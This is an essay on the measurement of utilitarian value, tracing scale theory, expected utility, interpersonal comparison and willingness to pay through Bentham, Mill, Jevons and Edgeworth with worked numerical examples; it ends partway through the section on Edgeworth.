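# Whether utilitarian value can be measured as one quantity to maximise, and how economic value differs from moral value

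## What maximising a single quantity requires

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories in which the right act is the one that produces the most good, with everyone's good counting equally. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham set out the classical version in the 1780s. In this version, the good is pleasure and freedom from pain, and the good in an outcome is the sum of the good each person gets.

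In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves divides textbook utilitarianism into three claims: pleasure makes a life go well, the goodness of an outcome is the sum of how well individual lives go, and we should bring about the best outcome. A person can accept any of these and reject the others. Bentham told his readers to sum, but Greaves finds no attempt in his work to justify summing rather than combining lives in some other way. Prioritarians, for instance, first apply a function that rises less steeply at higher levels of well-being, and then add the results, so a gain to someone badly off counts for more than an equal gain to someone well off.

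Adding up value requires numbers that represent how good each outcome is, usually called utilities. The word "utility" has caused a good deal of confusion because some writers use it for an amount of pleasure, others for satisfaction, and others for only a position in a ranking. Numbers can rank options, show how large one difference is compared with another, or be meaningfully added across people. Many numbers that rank options cannot be meaningfully added.

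### Hardness, temperature and length

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. Its members argued for seven years and made almost no progress, largely because they disagreed about what measurement is. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale had been the committee's test case, suggested in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that scales be classified by how much their numbers can be changed without losing the information they represent.

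The numbers on an ordinal scale show only which things rank higher. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well, so 1, 2, 3 could be replaced by 1, 50, 51. The classic example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which diamond scores 10, topaz 8 and gypsum 2. But as the philosopher Jacob Nebel remarks in *The Sum of Well-Being* (2023), there is no sense in which diamond's hardness is the sum of topaz's and gypsum's.

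An interval scale also carries information about differences. Its zero and unit are still arbitrary, so one can replace every value x by ax + b, where a is positive. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does this with a = 1.8 and b = 32. For example, 10, 20 and 40 °C are 50, 68 and 104 °F. The rise from 20 to 40 °C is twice the rise from 10 to 20 °C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit (36 degrees against 18). But 20 is twice 10, while 68 is only 1.36 times 50, which is why Stevens calls it meaningless to say that one value on such a scale is twice another.

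A ratio scale has a natural zero and only its unit is conventional, so the only permitted change is from x to ax, where a is a positive constant. Length, for example, has a ratio scale. A plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet, and zero means no length in either unit. Adding lengths also has a clear meaning, because two rods laid end to end have a combined length equal to the sum of their lengths. Adding temperatures has no comparable meaning. Two bodies at 2 °C do not have a "sum of temperatures" of 4 °C. Nebel points out that the 4 records the two bodies' combined distance from the freezing point of water, but that is a sum of differences from a chosen point.

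### Completeness and transitivity

Even a bare ranking of options requires two assumptions. Completeness means that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. (The formal versions use "at least as good as" in place of "better than".) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), numbers can represent a person's preferences over a finite set of options if and only if both assumptions hold.

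Completeness, the requirement that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them, seems reasonable when the options are investment portfolios. It seems less reasonable when one option is that two more people learn to read and the other is that two more people reach the age of sixty. Whether people meet the requirement depends on what a preference is. If it is whatever a person would choose, they meet it automatically, because a person who must choose will choose something. If it is a judgement that one option is better, a person may have no such judgement, and many philosophers see nothing irrational in that. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the person could fill in any missing preferences without breaking transitivity.

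The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone holds A, likes B at least as much as A, likes C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. She should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then to pay a dollar to swap C for A. She now has what she started with, less a dollar, and the trades can be repeated.

The philosopher Larry Temkin is not persuaded that transitivity must always hold. Someone might focus on speed when she compares cars A and B, safety when she compares B and C, and beauty when she compares A and C. She could then judge A better than B and B better than C, but not A better than C. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with, and that transitivity is part of what "better" means.

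Without transitivity, options can be ranked in a circle, each below another, so someone who wants to maximise has no top option to choose. Without completeness, there can be several options with nothing ranked above them and no fact about which to take. Giving each option a single number cannot represent this incompleteness, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

### Choosing under risk

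A person who knows exactly what each option will bring needs only an ordinal scale. She chooses the option with the highest number, and any renumbering that keeps the order gives the same choice.

When choices involve risk, numbers that only rank outcomes are not enough. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is found by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a gamble with even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an expected utility of 3, while a gamble with even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 has an expected utility of 2.5, so the first looks better. But if the numbers are only ordinal, we can replace 5 with 10, because the order of the four outcomes stays the same. The second gamble then has the higher expected utility, 5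 compared with 3, though nothing about the person or the outcomes has changed.

On an interval scale this reversal cannot happen. Replacing every utility u by au + b, where a is positive, turns each gamble's expected utility E into aE + b, so the order of the gambles stays the same. Nearly every real decision involves some uncertainty, so anyone who maximises expected utility needs at least an interval scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to construct one from a person's preferences among lotteries, if those preferences obey certain axioms.

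Economists once largely agreed that people choose what gives them more pleasure, so they treated utility as basic and derived preference from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences credits Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto with reversing this order. Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should keep to ordinal comparisons. When preference is basic, a utility number summarises a pattern of choice, whatever caused the pattern. A man who always picks whatever most harms his rival, however miserable it makes him, can have complete and transitive preferences. The outcome with the highest number for him is one that he will not enjoy and that nobody else has reason to want.

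Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a subtler version of this point against the economist John Harsanyi, who used lottery-based utilities to argue for utilitarianism. Many different sets of numbers rank risk-free outcomes in the same order. Squaring a set of positive numbers, for example, changes the gaps between them but not their order. Only some of these sets fit the expected-utility rule, and Sen and Weymark saw no reason to assume that those are the ones that measure how well a life goes. Greaves replies that before the 1940s words like "well-being" probably had no meaning precise enough for the question to have an answer, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose one. That seems a fair defence of Harsanyi, but it only works if the outcomes are already ranked by what is better for the person, so it doesn't help with the case of the man with the rival.

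### From one life to a population

A maximand is the quantity someone tries to make as large as possible. A single maximand for a whole population requires four things: something to measure, a scale for measuring it within one life, a way to compare one person's gains with another's, and a rule for combining the measurements across people.

The scale does not provide interpersonal comparisons (judgements that one person gains more, or less, than another loses). Suppose two people both rank a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Both also regard Bangkok as exactly as good as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 for each person, Bangkok is 0.75 for both. Yet one may find Cardiff blissful and Amsterdam a torment, while the other finds all three slightly disappointing.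 Adding their numbers together is like adding a Celsius reading to a Fahrenheit one, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

Suppose we fix a common unit, so that we can say Ann's gain is twice Bob's loss. Nebel accepts that this is enough to rank outcomes by total gains and losses, as long as the same people exist in all of them. Moving Bob's zero adds the same amount to his number in every outcome, so the change cancels when we compare totals. It doesn't cancel if Bob exists in only some of the outcomes. Whether an extra person raises the total depends on whether her number is above or below zero, and the zero on an interval scale is arbitrary.

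One could require that the ranking not depend on any arbitrary choice of zero. Given modest further assumptions, adding a person then makes things better exactly when her life is above the existing average. So in a world where every life is horrible, adding slightly less horrible lives would make things better, which Nebel regards as unacceptable.

Adding people's values also requires a common unit, even when the scale has a natural zero. Skyrms and Narens consider pleasure on a scale with a natural zero but no common unit, and find that multiplying people's positive values gives a meaningful result but adding them does not. Suppose outcome X gives Ann 4 and Bob 1, and outcome Y gives Ann 2 and Bob 2.5. X has the larger sum (5 against 4.5) and Y the larger product (5 against 4). If Bob's pleasure is then measured in units half the size, his numbers double. The sums become 6 for X and 7 for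 Y, so Y now has the larger sum. The products become 8 and 10, so their order stays the same. A utilitarian who wants to use the sum therefore has to specify how large Bob's unit is compared with Ann's.

Nebel's deeper worry is what it could mean to add one person's well-being to another's, since people's lives have no obvious counterpart to laying rods end to end. He considers several candidates, including joining segments within a life and joining whole lives in sequence, and finds that each carries controversial commitments about the good. He ends unsure whether a sum of well-being exists. Stevens thought that measurement theorists overemphasised physical addition, because someone with three suitable balances could make a set of standard weights without ever putting two weights in the same pan. This is a reason to think that a ratio scale of well-being is possible without an equivalent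 of joining rods, but it doesn't explain what a sum of two people's well-being would mean.

### Economic and moral valuation

Money appears to avoid these problems, because an amount of money has a natural zero, everyone's money is counted in the same unit, and dollars can be added. Economic valuation ranks things by what people would give up for them, usually in money. Its main measure is willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to obtain a thing. The legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill, in *Willingness to Pay*, quotes 2003 guidance from the US Office of Management and Budget that the measure captures "what individuals are willing to forgo to enjoy a particular benefit". Moral valuation means judging how much things matter, or what ought to be done, regardless of what anyone would pay.

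The option with the most economic value may not have the most moral value. In a hypothetical example, a clinic has one dose of a medicine. A rich bidder offers $500 for it to shorten his cold, and a poor bidder offers $200 because she will lose a limb without it. The rich bidder gets the dose if the clinic maximises the money bid, but the poor bidder gets it if the clinic wants to prevent the greater harm.

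The bidders may even agree about that. The rich bidder would presumably pay far more than $500 to save a limb of his own. Suppose he has $2 million and she has $400. His $500 bid is then 0.025% of his wealth, and her $200 bid is half of hers. If each further dollar adds less to a person's well-being than the one before (the principle of diminishing marginal utility), paying $500 may well reduce his well-being less than paying $200 reduces hers. Dollars provide a scale and a rule for combining people's bids, but treating the larger bid as the larger benefit is an interpersonal comparison of well-being, and a bad one in this case.

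Bar-Gill argues that, for someone who cares about welfare, willingness to pay matters only as a proxy for utility, which nobody can observe directly, and that the proxy gets worse as wealth becomes more unequal. When the people who benefit from a policy are not the ones paying for it, relying on each person's own willingness to pay can favour a policy that helps a rich person over one that would help a poor person more. He illustrates the inequality with US data, in which someone at the seventieth percentile of wealth has 14.7 times as much as someone at the thirtieth. Decades earlier, *Public Policy Toward Life Saving* (1979), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, began by showing a related conflict in health economics, where spending a health budget to save the most lives may be inconsistent with the willingness-to-pay criterion.

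An economist could fairly answer that a bid is evidence about demand and was never meant to show who deserves the dose. The political philosopher Michael Sandel (2013) considers this neutrality a limitation, arguing that economics conceived as a value-neutral science of behaviour has failed to give a convincing basis for deciding what should be for sale. If he is right, whether the clinic may hold an auction at all is a moral question that cannot be settled by looking at the bids.

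The poor bidder's claim does not depend on utilitarian arithmetic either. People can judge that losing a limb is worse than having a cold without a unit of harm, and someone who rejects utilitarianism could make the same judgement. But suppose that the same dose, diluted, would shorten 10,000 colds. A maximiser then needs to know how many times worse losing a limb is than having a cold for longer, not just that it is worse. This requires a unit of harm that applies across all 10,001 people.

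## Bentham's sum of pleasures and money as its measure, 1780s to 1860s

For Bentham, losing a limb and having a cold are both bad because they hurt. In *Happiness Is the Greatest Good*, an edited selection from his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he holds that people who talk about profit, convenience or mischief are talking about pleasure and pain under other names. If he is right, a common unit of harm would be a unit of pain, and the difficulty is how to measure it.

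### The hedonistic calculus

Chapter 4 of the *Introduction* contains the scoring procedure that later writers call the hedonistic or felicific calculus. The value of a pleasure to one person, considered by itself, depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Bentham adds fecundity, the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow, and purity, the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not. An evening of heavy drinking, for example, has low purity. The last factor is extent, the number of people the act affects.

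To score an act, Bentham starts with one of the people it affects most directly. He lists the pleasures and pains the act first produces and those that follow from them, and gives each a value. The pleasures minus the pains give the act's tendency for that person. He repeats this for everyone else affected, adds up the results separately for those who gain and those who lose, and takes the balance.

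Fecundity and purity don't need separate numbers because later sensations have their own entries in the list. Someone who multiplied a pleasure by its fecundity and also listed the pleasures it led to would count those pleasures twice.

The chapter doesn't explain how to combine intensity, duration and the rest into one value. Lander University's *The Hedonistic Calculus*, a set of notes for an ethics course, multiplies intensity by duration and then by probability, which seems the natural choice. Suppose a town council uses this method, with a further weight for nearness, to decide whether to allow an outdoor concert tomorrow night. A hundred people will attend, and eighty neighbours will be trying to sleep. For simplicity, everyone within a group feels the same. An asterisk marks each number that has no agreed unit.

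| Sensation | Intensity | Hours | Probability | Weight for nearness | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listener: the music | 5* | 2 | 0.9 | 1* | 9* |
| Listener: remembering it a week later | 2* | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9* | 2.7* |
| Listener: tiredness the next day | −1* | 4 | 0.5 | 1* | −2* |
| Neighbour: the noise | −4* | 2 | 1 | 1* | −8* |
| Neighbour: tiredness the next day | −2* | 3 | 0.5 | 1* | −3* |

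Each listener's balance is 9.7 and each neighbour's is −11. A hundred listeners gain 970 and eighty neighbours lose 880, which leaves a balance of 90, so the concert goes ahead. But if the intensity of the noise is −5 instead of −4, each neighbour's balance is −13, the neighbours lose 1,040, and the council should refuse. The procedure gives the council no way to determine which number is right, or whether a neighbour's 4 is the same size as a listener's 4.

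Other people can check the hours, the headcount and (with more trouble) the probabilities, but not the intensities. Warke (2000), in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*, reports that in 1822 Bentham called intensity "not susceptible of precise expression" and claimed that the other circumstances were. To account for nearness, he discounted later pleasures at the prevailing rate of interest, which is at least a definite number, though it comes from the market for loans. At 5% a year, the weight for a pleasure a week away would be 0.999 rather than 0.9.

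Multiplying intensity by duration also requires an intensity scale with a true zero. One hour at intensity 6 and two hours at intensity 3 both give a product of 6. But the zero of an interval scale is arbitrary, so we could add 2 to every intensity, which would change the products to 8 and 10. A plausible true zero is the point at which a sensation is neither pleasant nor painful. Lander University's notes use this zero and rate pleasure from 0 to 10, but they call the relation ordinal, and multiplying an ordinal number by hours is meaningless.

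Bentham could still make rough comparisons. *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013) cites an essay on lotteries in which he admits that it is hard to equate a pleasure valuable mainly for its intensity with one valuable mainly for its duration. But he could not believe that a moment's regret over a losing ticket outweighs the long pleasure of hoping to win. The article argues that he was committed to calculation despite such difficulties, because he thought that giving it up meant giving up reason. He wanted people to keep the full calculation in view, but did not expect them to carry it out before every moral judgement or law. He thought that their reasoning would be more exact the closer it came to that calculation.

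### Money as the measuring instrument

In notes for his theory of punishment, quoted in *Bentham on Mensuration*, Bentham wrote that money "is divisible into parts capable of being numbered", while pleasure and pain are not. He regarded money as the direct measure of the pleasure of receiving it and the pain of losing it, because it causes them. For pleasures and pains with other causes, he thought money was an exact measure and the only one available. In a passage quoted by openDemocracy, he told anyone dissatisfied with this measure to find a more accurate one or "bid adieu to politics and morals".

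Within one person's life, the idea of measuring pleasure by money is quite attractive. Suppose Ann would pay at most $30 for a concert and the same for a dinner. If she knows what both are like and wants them only for the pleasure, she presumably expects about as much pleasure from one as from the other. She has compared them without putting a number on the intensity of either. Bentham reasoned similarly about punishment, setting the exchange rate between a fine and a prison term by the offender's average daily earnings. He allowed exceptions, and accepted that money might not measure the pain of damaged honour.

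Using money to measure pleasure becomes a problem when people have different amounts of it. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham held that the richer of two people is likely to be the happier, but that the difference in happiness is smaller than the difference in wealth. This is an early statement of diminishing marginal utility. Bentham gave no formula for it, but a common one, which Daniel Bernoulli had used to analyse gambles in 1738, makes utility the logarithm of a person's wealth. For simplicity, the figures here use the natural logarithm of yearly income.

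An extra $1,000 raises utility by ln(11,000/10,000), or 0.0953, for someone on $10,000 a year, and by ln(101,000/100,000), or 0.00995, for someone on $100,000. The poorer person gains more than nine times as much. The richer person would need an extra $10,000 for an equal gain, because logarithmic utility depends on the proportional change in income, and both incomes would then rise by a tenth.

If $1,000 moves from the richer person to the poorer one, their combined income is still $110,000, so anyone who measures pleasure by adding up dollars has to call the transfer neutral. On the logarithmic scale, the richer person loses 0.0101 and the poorer person gains 0.0953, so the total rises by 0.0852. Dollars are also a poor measure of how much a fine hurts. On the same scale, a $1,000 fine lowers the poorer person's pleasure by 0.105 and the richer person's by 0.010. Bentham knew this too,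 and warned people drafting penal codes that the same nominal punishment is not the same real punishment for people of different fortunes.

Mitchell (1918), in *Bentham's felicific calculus*, says that one of Bentham's postulates is that money can serve as a common denominator, and finds that this conflicts with the diminishing utility of wealth. The conflict is real, but one can see why Bentham kept both. Moving small sums within one person's budget hardly changes what a dollar is worth to her, so money works tolerably well as a measure there. It fails when the sums are large or the people are unequally rich, which are the cases a legislator most needs to get right.

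The obvious repair is to weight each person's dollars. If utility is logarithmic and both people have the same curve, a small change in income should count for a tenth as much per dollar for someone on $100,000 as for someone on $10,000. But if the richer person gets ten times as much utility as the poorer one from any given proportional rise in income, her extra $1,000 is worth 0.0995, slightly more than his. Bentham left such differences out of his propositions about wealth. In the original French, which *Bentham on Mensuration* reproduces, he explains that an individual's particular sensibility is inscrutable, and that nobody could state a general proposition without setting it aside.

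That seems reasonable for a law covering a million people, unless the rich are systematically more sensitive to money than the poor. It is much less reliable for any particular pair of people.

### Whether Bentham meant a literal sum

Mitchell also lists the postulate that different people's happiness can be added, which Bentham himself had doubts about. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) opens with a passage in which Bentham says that "one man's happiness will never be another man's happiness" and compares adding them to adding 20 apples to 20 pears. Bentham added them anyway, treating the additivity of happiness as a fictitious postulate, as *Jeremy Bentham* (Binmore, 2011) recounts.

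The comparison with fruit is a weaker objection to adding pleasures than it seems. Apples and pears stay distinct when weighed together, but they still have a total weight. Two people's pleasures could likewise stay distinct and have a total, if there were a common unit for them. Bentham had no equivalent of the scale. Even with one, he would have needed a reason to care about the total, since some sums, such as the combined height of everyone in Bristol, are ones nobody has any reason to increase.

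The sum does settle an ambiguity in Bentham's best-known phrase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* records that in 1776 he made "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" the measure of right and wrong. Suppose one policy benefits ten people by 5 each and another benefits three people by 20 each. The first benefits the greater number, but the second produces the greater total, 60 against 50, so it is better under the chapter 4 procedure.

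In the economist Warke's reading, Bentham thought of happiness as a vector, a list with a separate entry for each kind of pleasure or pain, and not as a simple sum of pleasures. Each entry has a "dose", which is the expected duration of the sensation, discounted for delay. People respond to the same dose with different intensities, so an act has no value until the calculation includes someone's intensity weights.

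In Warke's example, two friends can visit a show of Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs, some of which religious authorities had condemned, or a smaller show by Ansel Adams. The Mapplethorpe show provides 12 units of visual pleasure, 6 of friendship and 8 of discomfort at impiety. The Adams show provides 6, 6 and 0 of the same three. Ben weights them at 0.3, 1.2 and −0.5, so he gets a total of 6.8 from Mapplethorpe and 9 from Adams. Geri weights them at 0.2, 0.8 and 0, so she gets 7.2 from Mapplethorpe and 6 from Adams. Adding the two friends' totals gives 14 for Mapplethorpe and 15 for Adams, so the sum favours the Adams show.

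Weighting the dimensions still gives each friend a single number in this example, and Warke adds those numbers together. His claim that happiness has many dimensions makes a difference only if the weights are imprecise, which he thinks they usually are. If Ben can say only that his weight for impiety is between −0.1 and −0.5, his total for Mapplethorpe could be anywhere from 10 down to 6.8. His total for Adams stays at 9, so Ben has no settled ranking of the two shows. Warke believes that Bentham expected his principle to give only rough answers in such cases.

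Adding the two friends' totals together requires a choice about how to scale each person's weights. Warke takes Bentham's rule "Everybody to tell for one, nobody for more than one" to mean that each person's weights should add up to the same number, in this case 1. Ben's negative weight is subtracted from his sum, so his other weights can be larger than Geri's. If the sizes of the weights, ignoring the minus sign, had to add up to 1, Ben's weights would all be halved. He would get 3.4 from Mapplethorpe and 4.5 from Adams, and the joint totals would be 10.6 and 10.5, so Mapplethorpe would win instead of Adams. Both methods treat the friends equally in some sense, and we can't tell from Bentham's maxim which to use. The maxim could also mean only that equally large pleasures count equally, whoever has them, which would give a more sensitive person more influence on the total.

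*Bentham on Mensuration* puts more emphasis on the arithmetic. It cites a note in which Bentham says that pleasures and exemptions from pain make up happiness as pence make up a pound. Pence are interchangeable, so the comparison is hard to reconcile with the reading that pleasures have no common denominator. Baujard (2010), in *Collective interest vs. individual interest in Bentham's Felicific Calculus*, is more cautious. She accepts that scholars can dispute whether the sum was Bentham's criterion, but not that he made collective welfare depend only on individual utilities.

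According to Baujard, this could mean either that social welfare is calculated from individual utilities or that it is greatest only when each individual's utility is greatest. The two can conflict, as they do for Ben and Geri, because the show that Geri likes less produces the larger total. Baujard concludes that a consistent follower of Bentham should put fairness before goodness.

The *Introduction* supports reading Bentham's sum literally. Bentham defines the community's interest as "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it", and in chapter 4 he tells the reader to "sum up the numbers" for each side and take the balance. Warke's evidence concerns how accurately anyone could find those numbers, and Bentham's own remarks about intensity support Warke on that point. Mitchell concluded that the calculus worked in practice as a way of classifying consequences rather than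 computing them, which fits both Bentham's text and Warke's evidence. A legislator who lists every group that a law will hurt, and for how long, has learned something useful even if she never reaches a total.

### Mill's higher and lower pleasures

John Stuart Mill, whom Bentham helped to educate, thought that a utilitarian should consider the quality of pleasures as well as their quantity. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he proposes that one pleasure is higher than another if people who know both well prefer it even when it brings more discontent, and "would not resign it for any quantity of the other pleasure" that their nature is capable of.

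Scholars dispute whether this was a departure from Bentham. Vergara's *Bentham and Mill on the "Quality" of Pleasures* contrasts Fred Wilson, who finds no distinction of quality in Bentham's *Introduction*, with Frederick Rosen, who thinks Bentham cared about quality as much as quantity. Warke thinks Mill followed Bentham. He takes Mill's "quantity" to be the dose and his "quality" to be the intensity of a person's response, which Bentham had already included. But Warke also quotes Mill calling the pleasures of the higher faculties "preferable in kind, apart from the question of intensity", which is hard to reconcile with reading quality as intensity.

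Pleasures can differ in quality and still be measured on a single scale. Suppose an hour of poetry counts for ten times as much as an hour of push-pin, a simple children's game. Eleven hours of push-pin then outweigh one hour of poetry, and the council can still add up the pleasures by including a column for quality in its table.

Taken as a claim about one life, Mill's condition requires only that the higher pleasure have a very large weight, because his "any quantity" is limited to what a person's nature is capable of. Someone who is awake for sixteen hours a day and lives to eighty has about 467,000 waking hours. If an hour of poetry counted for 500,000 times as much as an hour of push-pin, a lifetime of push-pin could not outweigh one hour of poetry. Mill's remark that quality can make quantity "in comparison, of small account" also suggests that the lower pleasure still counts for something.

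But the utilitarian sum covers more than one life. Two people who each spent a lifetime on push-pin would have about 934,000 hours between them, enough to outweigh the hour of poetry. If the higher pleasure must outweigh the lower one however many people enjoy the lower one, no finite weight is large enough. One would have to compare outcomes by their higher pleasures first and use the lower ones only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter before second. When both amounts can vary continuously, no single number for each outcome can reproduce that ordering. The ordering would also require a society to give up any amount of ordinary comfort for one more minute of poetry, a strange requirement for a utilitarian to accept.

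Mill's test could not supply the weight in any case, because learning that the judges prefer poetry to push-pin gives only a ranking. To get a weight, one would have to ask how many hours of push-pin they would accept in exchange. The economist W. S. Jevons, whom Warke quotes, also objected to the choice of judges. He called their verdict "entirely that of a packed jury", like asking vegetarians to judge a vegetable diet. People who have taken the trouble to know poetry well probably enjoyed it in the first place.

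### Money as a "store of satisfaction"

Lander University's notes attempt to complete Bentham's equation, which needs a weight for nearness, the number that the council had to guess for its listeners' memories. The notes propose deriving this weight from money, which they call a "store of satisfaction". Students ask themselves whether they would rather have $1 in one week or $10 in one month, and adjust the later amount until they have no preference. They repeat this for delays of up to twenty years. The table shows one student's answers from the notes, with the implied rate of growth added in the last column.

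| When the student gets the money | Amount as good as $1 in one week | Growth since the previous answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One month | $10 | tenfold in about three weeks |
| Six months | $44 | 4.4-fold in five months |
| One year | $110 | 2.5-fold in six months |
| Five years | $700 | 59% a year |
| Ten years | $5,000 | 48% a year |
| Twenty years | $12,000 | 9% a year |

The student is clearly impatient about something. But the questions are about dollars, and people have several reasons to want more dollars later that are unrelated to how they value later pleasure.

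One reason is that money earns interest. At 5% a year, $1 becomes $2.65 in twenty years, so someone who cares equally about pleasure at every date should still prefer $1 now to a promise of $2 then. A very impatient person who can borrow at the same rate should choose in nearly the same way, because if she is promised $3 in twenty years, she can borrow $1.13 against it and spend it now. Her curve would reflect the bank's rate, whatever her attitude to waiting. The same objection applies to Bentham's use of the interest rate to measure the pain of postponement. Warke suggests it would be more realistic for people to have their own discount rates, which differ between kinds of pleasure and pain.

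If prices rise by 3% a year, it will take $1.81 in twenty years to buy what $1 buys now. A student may also doubt that anyone will remember to pay.

An extra dollar also adds less utility the more money a person already has. Suppose the student lives on $10,000 a year, has logarithmic utility, and would spend each payment within a year of receiving it. An extra dollar now adds 0.0001. If the student still lives on $10,000 in twenty years, an extra $12,000 adds ln(2.2), or 0.79, which is about 7,900 times as much. If the student earns $100,000 by then, the $12,000 adds only ln(1.12), or 0.11, which is about 1,100 times as much. Even ignoring interest, prices and doubt, the same answer could mean that pleasure in twenty years counts for 1/7,900 of pleasure next week, or for 1/1,100. The ratio depends on the income the student expects, which the questions don't cover.

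A tentative suggestion in the notes is to use the slope of the curve as the weight for nearness. The slope is about $0.39 per day between one week and one month, and $1.92 per day between ten and twenty years. Weighting pleasures by this slope would make a pleasure in fifteen years count for about five times as much as one in two weeks, when the nearer pleasure should count for more.

Dividing by the amounts would at least make distant pleasures count for less. A pleasure in one month would get a weight of 1/10, and one in twenty years 1/12,000. But Bentham's procedure applies the same weights to pains, so an hour of agony in twenty years would count for no more than 0.3 seconds of the same agony next week. The student only said how large a cheque would make up for the wait, and never agreed to weigh pains this way.

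## From pleasure to satisfaction and exchange value, 1870s to 1920s

Bentham used money to measure pleasure because he could find nothing better. In the 1870s a group of economists instead used pleasure to explain prices. Jevons, the leading British figure, published his main book on the subject in 1871. Carl Menger in Vienna and Léon Walras in Lausanne reached similar results independently. Jevons accepted most of Bentham's account of pleasure and doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly. But he thought a theory of price didn't need such measurements, because it only requires comparisons between nearly equal pleasures, made by one person at the moment of hesitating between them.

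### The last unit bought

Jevons began by distinguishing the total utility of a good from the utility of a little more of it. He imagined a day's food cut into ten equal parts. A person who loses one part suffers little, but losing a second is noticeable, and each further loss is worse until the person starves. So the food as a whole has enormous utility, perhaps infinite, while the last part has hardly any.

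Economists now use "marginal utility" to mean the extra utility per unit from a small addition to the amount a person has. If u(x) is the total utility of an amount x, marginal utility is the slope of u at x, written u′(x). Jevons thought marginal utility eventually falls for every good as a person gets more of it, though he saw hardly any limit to the desire for things like art and science. Diminishing marginal utility of money is the same idea applied to dollars.

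Suppose a family can make its stock of barley into bread or beer. If another pound would add more utility as bread than as beer, the family should move a pound from beer to bread. It should stop when the marginal utilities are equal.

A shopper can do the same with dollars. Say she buys an amount x of bread at price p and an amount y of cheese at price q, with utilities u(x) and v(y). If she moves a dollar from cheese to bread, she gets 1/p more bread, which adds about u′(x)/p, and 1/q less cheese, which costs her about v′(y)/q. While the gain is larger than the loss, she should keep moving dollars. Each move lowers the marginal utility of bread and raises that of cheese, until she reaches the point where

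u′(x)/p = v′(y)/q.

At that point, marginal utility per dollar is the same for every good she buys. This common value, usually written λ, is her marginal utility of money.

The table uses invented utilities for a shopper who has $13 to spend on bread at $1 a loaf and cheese at $3 a piece.

| Unit | Utility of this loaf | Per dollar | Utility of this piece of cheese | Per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
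| First | 10 | 10 | 24 | 8 |
| Second | 8 | 8 | 18 | 6 |
| Third | 6 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Fifth | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Her best choice is four loaves and three pieces of cheese. The last loaf and the last piece each add 4 units of utility per dollar. The last piece costs three times as much as the last loaf and adds three times as much utility (12 against 4). Someone who knew only the prices and what she bought could infer that ratio of utilities.

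The inference holds only if she knows what she wants and buys some of each good in small enough units. If she bought no cheese, we would learn only that a first piece is worth no more to her than $3 spent on other things.

### Water and diamonds

Adam Smith remarked in 1776 that water is extremely useful but buys almost nothing, while a diamond has little use but buys a great deal. Marginal utility explains why. Suppose water costs $0.002 a litre and a small diamond costs $2,000. For someone who buys both, the last diamond adds roughly a million times as much utility as the last litre of water. But if she uses 150 litres a day, the last litre might be used to rinse a bucket, while the first two keep her alive.

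We can't work out the utility of those first two litres from the price. In the table, four loaves have a total utility of 28 and three pieces of cheese have a total of 54. If the first loaf had a utility of 1,000 instead of 10, bread would have the far larger total, but the shopper would buy the same food at the same prices. Her purchases depend on how the last units compare, so we can't work out total utility from them.

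They can't show how two people's utilities compare either. If Ann and Bob both buy bread at price p, the marginal utility of bread is p times λ for each of them, but each has a different λ. If Ann's λ is ten times Bob's, her last loaf adds ten times as much utility as his. We couldn't discover this from their purchases, because multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten also multiplies her λ by ten and doesn't change what she buys. Jevons recognised that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, and that nobody could discover the difference if it were the same in every respect.

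Jevons thought this did not matter, because a person weighs her motives only against her own other motives. That answer is good enough for explaining prices, but Jevons was also a utilitarian, and a utilitarian has to compare one person's gain with another's loss. He left that comparison to a higher calculus of right and wrong, and limited economics to the ordinary wants that people satisfy by labour and trade, which he considered the lowest rank of feelings. The higher calculus would have to show how people should use their wealth for the good of others, but he did not supply it.

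### Edgeworth's unit of pleasure

The economist F. Y. Edgeworth tried to define a unit of happiness in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He argued that people could no longer avoid comparing one person's happiness with another's "if there is to be any systematic morality at all". His unit of intensity was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. Anyone who experiences one unit of intensity for one unit of time counts for one, so a quantity of happiness has three dimensions: intensity, time and the number of people.

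Edgeworth argued that every just-noticeable increase in pleasure should count equally. If someone prefers one such increase to another, and people choose only for the sake of pleasure, the preferred increase must contain more pleasure. But then it must consist of at least two noticeable steps, so it was not the smallest noticeable increase. Edgeworth admitted that this was not a proof, and compared it to the rule in probability theory that cases count as equally likely when we have no reason to favour one over another.

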